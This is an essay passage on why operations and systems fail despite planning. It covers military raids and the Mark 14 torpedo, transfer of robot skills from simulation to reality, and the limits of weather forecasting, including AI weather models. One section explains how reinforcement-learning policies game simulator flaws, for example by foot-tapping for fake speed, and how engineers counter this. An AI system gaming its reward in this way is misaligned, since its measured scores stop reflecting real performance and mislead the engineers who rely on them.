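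The crash did not stop the raid, because the planners had kept a Chinook, a large transport helicopter, on standby. It flew in while the SEALs searched the buildings and killed bin Laden. The SEALs destroyed the damaged Black Hawk and left after about forty minutes on the ground, with no casualties of their own.

### Two transports stuck in the sand

On 3 April 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian missile brought down an American F-15E fighter. Rescuers reached the pilot within hours. The second crew member, a colonel, hid in a mountain crevice for two days while Iranian forces searched for him.

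*Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that the planners chose among at least four plans. Low cloud made a rescue by helicopter alone harder, and American intelligence indicated that the Iranians expected one, so the planners decided to land two MC-130J transports, a special operations version of the C-130, on farmland ten miles from the colonel. Crews would unload small helicopters, assemble them in about 15 minutes and fly seven minutes to the ridge. This reduced the risk from the cloud but made the mission depend on the ground at the landing strip.

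The helicopters brought the colonel back, but the transports could not take off. The Irish Times' *'We got him'*, which reprints a New York Times account, reports that the nose gear of one or possibly both had stuck in sandy dirt. After trying for hours to free the wheels, the commandos called in three replacement aircraft, which left at sunrise. American forces destroyed both transports and the small helicopters, which the replacements could not carry.

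Accounts of what went wrong differ. In *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course*, Stewart, Ali and Pamuk (2026) quote an American official who said the transports had a mechanical failure, and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) cites a regional official who described a technical malfunction. The next day President Trump blamed wet, sandy ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rescue of DUDE 44*. In September, Slayton (2026) also described deep sand in *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops*. Sand is the more likely cause, since the later and more detailed accounts agree on it, though they may all go back to the same few officials. Early reports were unreliable on other points as well. A source told Stewart and colleagues that the colonel had sprained an ankle, but the colonel said in September that his parachute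 had partly failed and he had broken his back.

A better planner might not have foreseen the sand. Engineers can measure how much weight soil will bear, but they have to do it on site, and rain changes the result. According to The New York Times, special operations forces had prepared the strip earlier for possible rescues, so they may have known the ground when it was drier. With the colonel in hiding and search parties nearby, they had little time to check again.

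The second transport was a poor backup for the first because the same sand trapped both, and a third might have sunk too. The replacements were a better backup because they were a different kind of aircraft. They were turboprops made for short strips, much smaller and lighter than the transports, so the soil did not trap them.

Having this many spare aircraft also requires wealth. Trump said that the second rescue involved 155 aircraft, including 48 refuelling tankers, although many were there to mislead the Iranians about the colonel's location. *The U.S. military set up an improvised airfield deep inside Iran* (Ma, 2026) quotes an analyst who estimated that four to seven aircraft were lost in the whole episode. A cleverer planner with only two transports could have chosen a better strip or a lighter load, but could not have sent for three more aircraft.

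### Three faults in one torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. A submarine could carry two dozen torpedoes, but the extra ones did not help because all Mark 14s had the same defects. Each cost about $10,000, and under the tight budgets of the 1930s the navy's Bureau of Ordnance had tested them almost entirely with dummy warheads.

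The torpedo had three main faults. It ran about three metres too deep, partly because live warheads were heavier than the practice ones, and partly because water flowing past the depth sensor lowered the pressure there, so the sensor gave too shallow a reading. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to detect a ship's steel and go off under the keel, but in combat it often went off too early or not at all. Its designers had developed it in New England, where the Earth's magnetic field differs from the field in much of the Pacific. Finally, the firing pin that was supposed to set off the warhead on impact tended to jam when the torpedo hit a hull squarely at full speed, though it was more likely to work in a glancing hit.

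Each fault in the torpedoes made another harder to detect. A torpedo that passed harmlessly under a ship could look badly aimed, and the bureau tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed how deep they had run. The bureau accepted the result that August. Once crews had corrected the depth, early explosions became a more obvious problem. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder, which left the torpedoes dependent on the firing pin.

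In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker and fired torpedo after torpedo into its side from an almost perfect position, but they did not explode. The captain kept one torpedo for inspection. Lockwood's staff then fired others at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads with working exploders from a crane onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten exploders failed when they hit the plate squarely. Workshops made lighter firing pins, and submarines began to carry reliable torpedoes that autumn, almost two years into the war.

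An invented example shows why removing one fault can seem to make another worse. Suppose that 60 of every 100 well-aimed torpedoes pass under the target. The other 40 hit it, but half of them fail to explode, so the crews see 20 explosions and 20 duds. After somebody corrects the depth, all 100 hit, and the crews see 50 explosions and 50 duds. An officer who counted only duds would conclude that the correction had made the firing pins worse.

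This case strongly supports the view that better thinking would prevent many failures. Simple equipment exposed the faults, and a planner who had asked how the tests differed from combat could have used it before the war. But the planner would still have needed to fire real torpedoes, because the drawings did not show how the pin would behave in a collision at 46 knots. Combat provided poor evidence, since a crew hiding under water could rarely tell why an attack had failed.

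### The forecast for Normandy

Planners of the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944 wanted moonlight for the airborne troops and a low tide soon after dawn. Only 5, 6 and 7 June offered both, and the next suitable tides came about two weeks later. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, had provisionally chosen 5 June. His chief meteorologist, James Stagg, had to combine the views of three forecasting teams that disagreed. An American team thought the weather on the 5th would be good enough, while British forecasters expected strong winds and low cloud.

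Early on 4 June, Stagg advised against landing the next day, and Eisenhower postponed the landing by 24 hours, although some ships had already sailed. That evening Stagg predicted a short improvement for 6 June, and Eisenhower decided to go. Both forecasts were broadly right. The Germans had fewer weather reports from the Atlantic and thought a landing unlikely in such conditions, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had gone home to Germany. A severe storm began on 19 June, one of the next possible dates for the landing, and wrecked an artificial harbour off the American beaches.

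The forecasters had to predict the weather only a day or two ahead, and Eisenhower could act on their forecast because the plan allowed more than one possible day for the landing. If it had allowed only 5 June, he would have had to choose between landing in a gale and calling off the invasion. Better reports from the Atlantic also mattered, and they came from ships, aircraft and weather stations rather than from more thought about the same data.

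Even on 6 June the sea was rough. At Omaha, one of the American beaches, a tank battalion launched 29 tanks fitted with canvas screens to keep them afloat, and 27 of them sank. Officers of another battalion, whose tanks had equally weak screens, judged the waves too high and had their landing craft take the tanks to the beach. The landing as a whole survived the loss because the Allies were sending so many other units.

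### Spare means and time

In these successes, the force had another way to finish the job and enough time to use it. Eagle Claw also had spare helicopters, but too few of them, and little darkness left. The navy needed longer to find the faults in the Mark 14 torpedo, and it had that time only because one bad torpedo could not lose the war.

The two needs depend on each other. Suppose a stranded force has a 20% chance of discovery in each hour it waits. Its chance of staying undiscovered is 64% over two hours but only 26% over six. A spare two hours away is therefore more than twice as likely to arrive before the force is discovered as one six hours away. In Iran, the Americans gained time by bombing roads, jamming electronics and spreading false reports that the colonel was on the move. A capable planner can help a good deal by keeping a spare close, choosing one with different weaknesses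 and making discovery less likely.

### What a fair count would need

Four cases can suggest an explanation but cannot show how often it holds. People remember these operations because something dramatic happened in them. If 30 of 1,000 raids fail, and historians write about all 30 failures but only 30 of the successes, half the raids their readers learn about will be failures, although only 3% of all raids failed. Selection can also exaggerate the value of spares, since a raid saved by a standby helicopter makes a better story than one that failed even though a standby was available.

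To count fairly how often breakdowns upset military operations, researchers would first use orders and plans to list every operation of one type over a fixed period, including cancelled and uneventful missions, before looking at the results. For each operation, they would record every breakdown, including harmless ones; what spares the force had; how long it could wait; and whether it achieved aims written down beforehand. They could then compare operations with similar breakdowns but different spares. Secrecy makes such a list hard to compile for special operations.

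Accident statistics show why the list has to include uneventful missions. In *Military Readiness*, written for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, Maurer (2026) reports that American special operations forces had more than 3,600 on-duty accidents outside combat between 2012 and 2022. About 80% happened in training, and parachuting and diving accounted for about 40% of those. Without the number of jumps and dives, these figures can't show whether parachuting is more dangerous than other training. Maurer does give an accident rate for the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The Marine Corps had 8.6 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2015 to 2022, and 13.9 in 2023 and 2024.

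### How often aircraft are ready

The most systematic public data are on readiness. An aircraft's mission capable rate is the share of time it can fly and perform at least one of its missions, and its full mission capable rate is the share of time it can perform all of them. The figures for the F-35 fighter come from GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026). The average across Air Force aircraft types comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. Air Force Times (2025) reports an average that gives more weight to larger fleets.

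| Fleet and measure | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| F-35, mission capable | 67% (2021) | 44% (2025) |
| F-35, full mission capable | 38% (2021) | 25% (2025) |
| Air Force, simple average of aircraft types | 71% (2022) | 67% (2024) |
| Air Force, weighted by fleet size | – | 62% (2024) |

Poor readiness is a long-standing problem. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022) found that only four of 49 types of military aircraft met their readiness goals in most years from 2011 to 2021, and 26 never met them. According to Maurer, the army's standard Chinook met its goal in none of the ten years to 2024, and the standard C-130J in only one. Variants of both took part in the operations in Pakistan and Iran. Official rates can also overstate a fleet's readiness. Peck (2026) explains in *US Air Force tanker availability figures may be inflated, study finds* that a tanker that can carry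 cargo but cannot refuel other aircraft still counts as mission capable.

At a rate of 44%, a commander who wants eight working F-35s needs about 18 on average. But the rates don't measure the chance that an aircraft will break down during a mission. Commanders can pick their best machines for an important operation, and mechanics can spend weeks preparing them.

Low rates do not show a physical limit either. GAO attributes the F-35's problems partly to a shortage of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, and Maurer blames a lack of trained mechanics for the trouble with the Chinook and the C-130J. The F-35 programme also paid its contractor bonuses for readiness levels that did not match what the armed services required. Better management could correct the bonuses quickly, but the shortages of parts and mechanics would take longer to fix because suppliers of key parts already lack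 capacity and new mechanics need training.

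## How well skills learned in simulation carry over to real machines

The helicopter crew at Abbottabad had trained beside chain-link fences and then had to hover between solid walls. Engineers who train robots in simulation face the same mismatch between training and real conditions, but they can study it more exactly because they can run the same control policy many times in the simulator and on the machine.

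Researchers use simulators because robots need a lot of practice. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, taught a humanoid robot to climb stairs by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once on a single graphics card. Even at real-time speed, each hour of simulation would have provided about 170 days of experience. Early attempts on real robots would have damaged them, and somebody would have had to pick them up after every fall.

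### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues list many ways simulators simplify the world. Most treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, though real limbs bend and vibrate under load. Simulated motors respond at once, but real ones lag, and hidden filters and safety limits alter commands before they reach the motors. A battery's voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard, which weakens the motors just when they need the most force. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by fast movement. As joints wear and motors heat up, the robot also gradually becomes less like the simulated version.

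Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping. To save time, simulators usually approximate contact as a few touching points or as springs that push the objects apart. A simulated hand may therefore hold an object that a real hand would drop.

More computing power helps with some of these errors because it allows more detailed shapes and shorter time steps, but it can't show how much slack a particular gearbox has.

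### Two kinds of gap

Aljalbout and colleagues express the reality gap as a formula. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a the action it takes. The simulator gives a probability distribution T_sim(s, a) for what happens next, and the real world has its own distribution, T_real(s, a). The reality gap in the robot's movements is

E[D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a))],

where D measures how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur in reality. A similar formula compares simulated and real sensor readings.

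Policies trained in the same simulator can differ in their performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the real and simulated speeds of drones that learned by racing an opponent differed by 0.43 metres per second on average, compared with 0.76 for drones trained by another method. Neither kind crashed in simulation, but the drones that learned by racing crashed less often in real flights.

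A simulator doesn't have to be perfect, and some errors matter more than others. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model accurate mainly near good behaviour led to better control than a uniformly accurate one. In other experiments, robots did better when engineers chose the model's physical values for good control rather than for the best match to the data. A small gap between performance in simulation and in reality isn't enough on its own, since a robot that falls over immediately in both has a gap of zero.

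### How a policy exploits errors

Training in simulation rewards a policy for scoring well, even when the score comes from an error in the simulator. Suppose a simulator lets a foot sink slightly into the floor and then pushes it out too hard. A simulated robot may gain speed from these pushes by tapping its feet rapidly. Training will then favour tapping, although on a real floor it would only shake the robot.

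Such a flaw may barely affect the reality gap. Suppose a robot could use any of 1,000 gaits, each of which moves it at about one metre per second in reality. The simulator predicts the speed of 999 of them to within 1%, but gives 1.5 metres per second for the last. Its average error is about 1%, but training for speed picks the gait with the 50% error. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the error comes from a fixed flaw, so the search can find it every time. Engineers who compared the simulator with recordings of ordinary walking would miss the flaw, because the real robot had never moved that way.

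To discourage such tricks, engineers commonly subtract points for large or jerky movements. They may also run the robot slowly at first, because delays and wrong forces matter less at low speed.

### How errors grow over a long task

Small errors can add up over many steps. One measure of the distance between two probability distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose each simulated step is off by at most e in total variation, and the robot earns between 0 and 1 point per step. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions can differ by at most te, so the expected points for the next step can also differ by at most te. Adding this up over H steps gives a maximum difference of

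eH(H − 1)/2,

or about eH²/2. Since the robot can earn at most H points, the error is at most about eH/2 of the maximum. If e is 0.001, that is 5% for 100 steps and 50% for 1,000. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason why some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps ahead when they use a model learned from data.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula exaggerates the error in long tasks. If the simulator scores each state correctly, the exact worst case is

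H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e.

A skill learned in simulation can carry over poorly if, for example, the robot never falls in simulation but in reality has a chance e of falling at each step and can't get up. A robot that can get up does far better. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical robot that falls just as often but recovers in ten steps on average.

| Steps, with e = 0.001 | Simple bound | Exact worst case | Loss if the robot recovers |
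|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | No useful limit | 90% | 1% |

Total variation can also make a harmless error look serious. If a simulator predicts that a foot will land exactly 10 centimetres ahead and it lands 10.1 centimetres ahead, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value. A robot that senses where its foot is can correct for this error in its next step.

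### Measuring the machine

The most direct way to deal with the reality gap is system identification, which means adjusting the simulator until it matches measurements of the real machine.

In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) calibrated a simulated motor against a real one taken from a two-legged robot. They fixed the real motor to a table with a rod as its load, sent it varied commands and recorded how it moved. They then adjusted the simulated motor's inertia, friction and damping until its movements matched the recordings.

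Before the adjustment, a policy that worked on the real robot made the simulated one fall over. The adjustment cut the error in the simulated robot's final position from 1.13 metres to 0.16. The researchers then trained a new walking policy in each version of the simulator and tried both on the real robot. In seven seconds, the robot covered 1.64 metres with the policy from the adjusted simulator and 1.12 metres with the policy from the original. It turned 27 degrees off course with the first and 109 degrees with the second. The original simulator was easy to improve on, though, because its motors had no friction or damping.

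System identification takes time on the machine and can risk damaging it. Kovalev and colleagues found that a neural network could also model the motor, but its predictions were unreliable where they had little data, and collecting more could have damaged the motor. A model with only three parameters can be fitted with less data, but it can't represent effects that those parameters don't cover.

Measurements can also leave the cause of an effect unclear. In an example from Aljalbout and colleagues, a block that is hard to push across a table may be heavy, rough or both. Not knowing which may not matter if the robot only has to push the block, but it matters if the robot has to lift it.

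### Training for a range of machines

Domain randomization changes the simulator's values for things such as mass, friction, delays and lighting from one practice run to the next, so the policy has to learn behaviour that works for all of them. This requires no measurements, but a policy that has to handle the whole range may be too cautious for any particular robot.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares randomization with measurement. The task was to control a pendulum with a motor. A second simulator with hidden settings stood in for the real machine, so the researchers knew the true settings and could repeat the experiment many times. The pendulum in the training simulator started with a mass of 1 and a length of 1, while the hidden pendulum had a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5.

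The researchers allowed 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 measured runs of the hidden pendulum under random motor commands, and used them to estimate its mass and length. They then trained policies either on the estimate alone or on one of four ranges around it, the widest extending 50% in each direction. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 250 training runs. The score was a total penalty, so numbers closer to zero were better.

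| Measured runs | Values used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original guess | −771 |
| 0 | Full plausible range, 0.3 to 3 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate | About −420 |
| 10 | Estimate | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate | −337 |

Ten measured runs produced 98% of the improvement that 50 did. Once the researchers had any measurements, policies trained on the estimate alone did best, and training on the widest range worsened the score by 165 to 198 points. Without measurements, training on the full plausible range barely helped, even though that range included the true values.

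The estimates didn't have to be very accurate to help. After 50 runs, their error was still more than half that of the original guess, yet the policies scored more than 400 points better.

These conditions favoured measurement, because both pendulums obeyed the same equations and only two numbers were unknown. Real simulators often use a wrong equation. If a simulator treats a flexible arm as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make the simulated arm bend, so measuring or randomizing these values cannot correct the physics. Randomization may still make a policy more tolerant of the error. Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Valassakis and colleagues in which pushing the simulated robot with random forces worked about as well as online adaptation when the model was wrong. In Rizvi and Tomar's own experiment, randomizing over a wide range helped significantly when they had no measurements and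 the hidden pendulum differed even more from the guess.

### Learning on the real machine

In online adaptation, a policy adjusts to the machine while the machine is running. Rapid motor adaptation, one such method, first trains a policy in a simulator with access to hidden properties such as the friction of the ground. A second network then learns to estimate these properties from the robot's recent movements, and the policy uses the estimates on the real robot. This method needs no measurements beforehand, but the robot has to move before the policy can adjust, and a part may jam or slip in that time. The second network's estimates may also be wrong in conditions that never occurred in training.

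In fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on the real robot. This can correct for effects that nobody thought to put in the simulator, because those effects are present in the real trials. According to Rizvi and Tomar, other researchers substantially improved a pendulum policy with only 20 to 50 real trials. But real trials are slow, wear out the machine and can be dangerous. The policy may also need more training after a repair.

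Engineers often combine these remedies. *E2E-Fly* (2026) used system identification, delay correction, randomization and simulated sensor noise to make a simulated drone respond almost exactly like the real one. Policies trained in this simulation flew the real drone without further adjustment.

### Flying and walking

Drone racing is one of the areas where simulated training works best. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi with a drone that had only one camera and a motion sensor. The drone reached 100 kilometres per hour and beat three human world champions in knockout races.

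*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that its control networks finished about 90% of simulated flights in which the drone's properties varied by up to 30%. The most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights, or 88%. The two rates are close partly by chance, because the simulator did not model the vision errors that caused some real crashes, and most of this network's failures came from hardware or development problems. The simulator predicted lap times much better than success rates. On the fastest lap, the drone stayed stable even though the measured forces sometimes fell outside the 30% range used in the simulated tests.

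Walking has also transferred well. The humanoid robot that Yu and colleagues trained succeeded in nearly all of 1,000 simulated trials on each type of terrain, and in all 20 trials on real stairs. Twenty successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, but a longer outdoor test gives stronger evidence. The robot walked 1.3 kilometres in 40 minutes without a misstep or a restart, choosing 50 actions per second, or about 120,000 in all. If each action had a 0.001 chance of causing an error that the robot could not correct, it would have walked for only about 20 seconds on average.

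A perfect score in simulation can hide differences between policies. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), two policies climbed simulated stairs every time, but on real stairs one succeeded in all ten trials and the other in eight. The two falls could be bad luck, but the policy that fell had trained without a penalty for stepping on edges and placed less of its foot on each stair. Foot placement was therefore a better warning than the simulated success rate.

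### Fitting parts together

Robots have more trouble with tasks in which parts must fit closely. In *CoRMA*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on inserting a peg, meshing a gear and threading a nut. They compared their method, which adapts online, with an earlier one called FORGE. Both methods used force sensors, and in the real-world tests the researchers gave both a target position about three millimetres off to imitate camera error.

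| Task | FORGE, simulated | FORGE, real | CoRMA, simulated | CoRMA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 99% | 3 of 24 (13%) | 60% | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Gear | 100% | 5 of 20 (25%) | 93% | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Nut | 68% | 0 of 20 | 91% | 16 of 27 (59%) |

An engineer who chose a peg policy by its simulated results would have picked the one that did much worse on the real arm. There were few trials, but even allowing for chance, FORGE's true success rate on the real peg was probably no higher than 31%. The comparison may have disadvantaged FORGE somewhat, because its designers built it for a different arm and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to theirs.

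*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same kind of task. The researchers trained policies entirely in simulation to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of only 0.02 millimetres. They then tested four shapes on a real robot, with 20 attempts each.

| Shape | With force sensing | Without force sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20 | 15 |
| Hexagon | 20 | 10 |
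| Triangle | 17 | 14 |
| L-shape | 18 | 6 |

With force sensing, the robot succeeded in 94% of attempts overall, about the same as in simulated tests on familiar parts. When the peg hit the rim, the policy responded to the measured force by moving the peg until it fitted. One policy trained only on a simulated hexagon also succeeded in 95% of attempts on eight real tasks that were not in its training.

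Ma and colleagues first guided the arm to each hole by hand to record its position, which made the task easier than in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. When they deliberately gave the robot a position two to three millimetres off, it inserted the hexagon in 11 of 15 attempts with force sensing and 7 of 15 without. Knowing the position clearly helped, but this does not fully explain why FORGE did so badly, since FORGE also used force sensing and its target was off by a similar distance.

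Handling is harder still when a robot must first pick up the part and turn it round. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand did this and then inserted the part in ten out of ten trials with a clearance of 10 millimetres, nine with 2 millimetres and six with half a millimetre. Across 60 trials of this and two other tasks, the robot failed 18 times. It dropped the object eight times, ran out of time six times and lost track of the object's position four times, so better contact physics alone would not have prevented all the failures.

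Flying and walking skills transfer better than peg insertion partly because they tolerate larger errors. A drone that is a few centimetres off course can correct itself before the next gate, and a foot can usually land slightly off target without harm. A peg with 0.02 millimetres of clearance may jam because of an error too small for a camera to detect, and pushing harder can make the jam worse.

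### More computation or more measurement

More simulated practice can improve real performance. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on three long tasks that combined walking with handling objects. People controlled a simulated robot to produce 45 successful demonstrations, and software turned these into 4,800 variations. The real robot succeeded in 43.3% of attempts after training on 100 simulated demonstrations, and in 66.7% after training on 800. In a matched comparison, policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 46.7%.

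But the extra practice was useful partly because the simulator resembled the real room. Yang and colleagues had built it from smartphone pictures and had separately filmed the objects the robot would handle. They used this small amount of real data to generate a large amount of simulated practice.

Skills learned in a badly matched simulator carry over much less well. *Tac2Real* (2026) compared policies trained to insert a peg by touch in different simulations of a soft fingertip sensor. A policy from the researchers' own simulator, which they had calibrated against the real sensor, succeeded in 55 of 60 real attempts (92%). A policy from another simulator did well in simulation but succeeded in only 15% of real attempts, because the real fingertip deformed differently. Without the part of the calibration that used the task itself, the researchers' own method succeeded significantly less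 often.

Better analysis can reduce the number of measurements needed. Rizvi and Tomar moved their pendulum at random, and they expect that they could find its mass and length in fewer runs with well-chosen movements. The Delft drone team needed to know the angle of its camera, which sat on a flexible mount and shifted whenever the drone crashed. The organisers' equipment could not measure the new angle precisely enough, so the team flew a lap or more with a cautious network, compared the gates in the pictures with their known shapes, and calculated the angle from the differences. The team could not have found the angle in simulation, but it needed only one real flight to calculate it after each crash.

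## How far weather and other chaotic systems can be predicted

The Delft team could correct its camera angle after one flight because a small error in the angle stays small. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurement helps much less. Weather is the best-studied example.

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size E₀, and errors double every d days. The error reaches size E after

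d × log₂(E/E₀) days.

Let the error be 1 when the forecast is no better than the weather of a random day from the same season. If errors double every two days and start at 0.01, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state adds 2 × log₂(10), or 6.6 days. A forecast 90 days ahead would need a starting error of about one part in 35 trillion. That precision is unachievable in practice, but under this formula a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any length.

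### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a final limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. An error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and then to the storm.

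Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that a model with perfect observations can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its owners then halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are in smaller features. If these errors grow twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and infinitely many halvings would give

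7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, express the same idea as a formula. They let the growth rate rise as the error shrinks, so that it equals a/Eᵝ. The forecast then lasts

(1 − E₀ᵝ)/(aβ) days.

They fitted this to published figures on error growth in an American global weather model, and found a = 0.1 and β = 0.63.

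| Starting error | Days, if errors always double every two days | Days, by Brisch and Kantz's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.001 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.0001 | 26.6 | 15.8 |
| Almost zero | No limit | 15.9 |

The later rows of the fit are an extrapolation, because the weather model's boxes were too large to contain small eddies.

In real air, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. Below that size, errors grow at a constant rate, so extra precision extends the forecast again, but only slightly, according to a formula in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026). For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, extending the forecast by 100 seconds would require dividing the error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. Long before the error became that small, the random motion of molecules would disturb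 the air in ways that nobody could measure or control.

Lorenz's argument is not a proof, and Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own calculation is that it used an equation for two-dimensional flow. Small eddies may also matter less in practice than Lorenz argued. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms in which the largest starting errors were in the broadest weather patterns. They concluded that such errors, rather than small-scale errors spreading to larger scales, may often limit regional forecasts. If so, better observations of large patterns would still improve those forecasts.

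### Current estimates of the limit

Brisch and Kantz report that the useful range of weather forecasts grew by about a day per decade over three or four decades, reaching around ten days by 2019. The familiar two-week limit predates most of that progress. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the limit to a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days, and calls the limit a hypothesis.

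Later estimates are a little higher. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a study in which reducing starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. More detailed simulations gave 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random errors, extended skill to about 23 days. These studies define a useful forecast differently, but most suggest that forecasts could be extended by about another week. At a day per decade, that would take until late in the century.

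Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They started it from a reconstruction of the weather on a past date, compared its forecast with what had happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 that they tuned over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

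Nobody can forecast this way, because tuning the starting state requires knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim argued that it still shows what is possible. If small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have followed the real weather for a month.

But the adjusted starting states might have been compensating for errors in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim used them in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on the fourth day fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In November 2026, they reported a more direct test in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state unchanged and tuned GraphCast's internal settings separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from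 tuning the starting state. Tuning the settings separately for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. A model tuned this freely may only be fitting one particular stretch of weather, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction.

In physics-based weather models, very small errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as Lorenz expected. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models generally lack this rapid growth, which they attribute to training data that leave out small, fast changes. The version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time showed no rapid growth of small errors and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed something close to rapid growth, and its forecasts were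 useful for only two days.

GraphCast's forecasts may stay accurate for a month partly because the model leaves out the process that Lorenz thought would ruin them. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that this process hardly affects large weather patterns in the real atmosphere. That could be true, but their later results have weakened the evidence for it. Two to three weeks remains the best-supported range for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

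### What AI has added

AI has improved forecasts well inside this limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a hurricane model that the company published in *Nature* in August 2026. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this gain with about a decade of earlier progress. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so it can generate 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

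It has also done well on new storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's errors in predicting storm paths were up to 30% smaller at five days than those of the center's official forecasts, which human forecasters prepare with the help of many models. Its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate as the center's. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed toward Louisiana.

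The improvement in accuracy came mainly from learning more from existing records, not from a new generation of satellites. This supports the view that greater intelligence can remove some failures. Imperfect models caused part of the error that people might have blamed on chaos. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models do well because they learn the average effect of small-scale weather on large-scale weather without having to follow every small error. They also mention an old estimate that gives reason for caution about declaring a forecast impossible. It held that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models use about 40 years, although physics-based models helped to compile those records.

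Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which the new AI models struggled with extremes beyond those in their training data. Lowry reports that the DeepMind model's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell at first jumped around far more than the official ones, though they were more accurate. The hurricane center accepts slightly larger errors in return for steadier forecasts, because officials can't keep reversing an evacuation.

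### Planning without a long forecast

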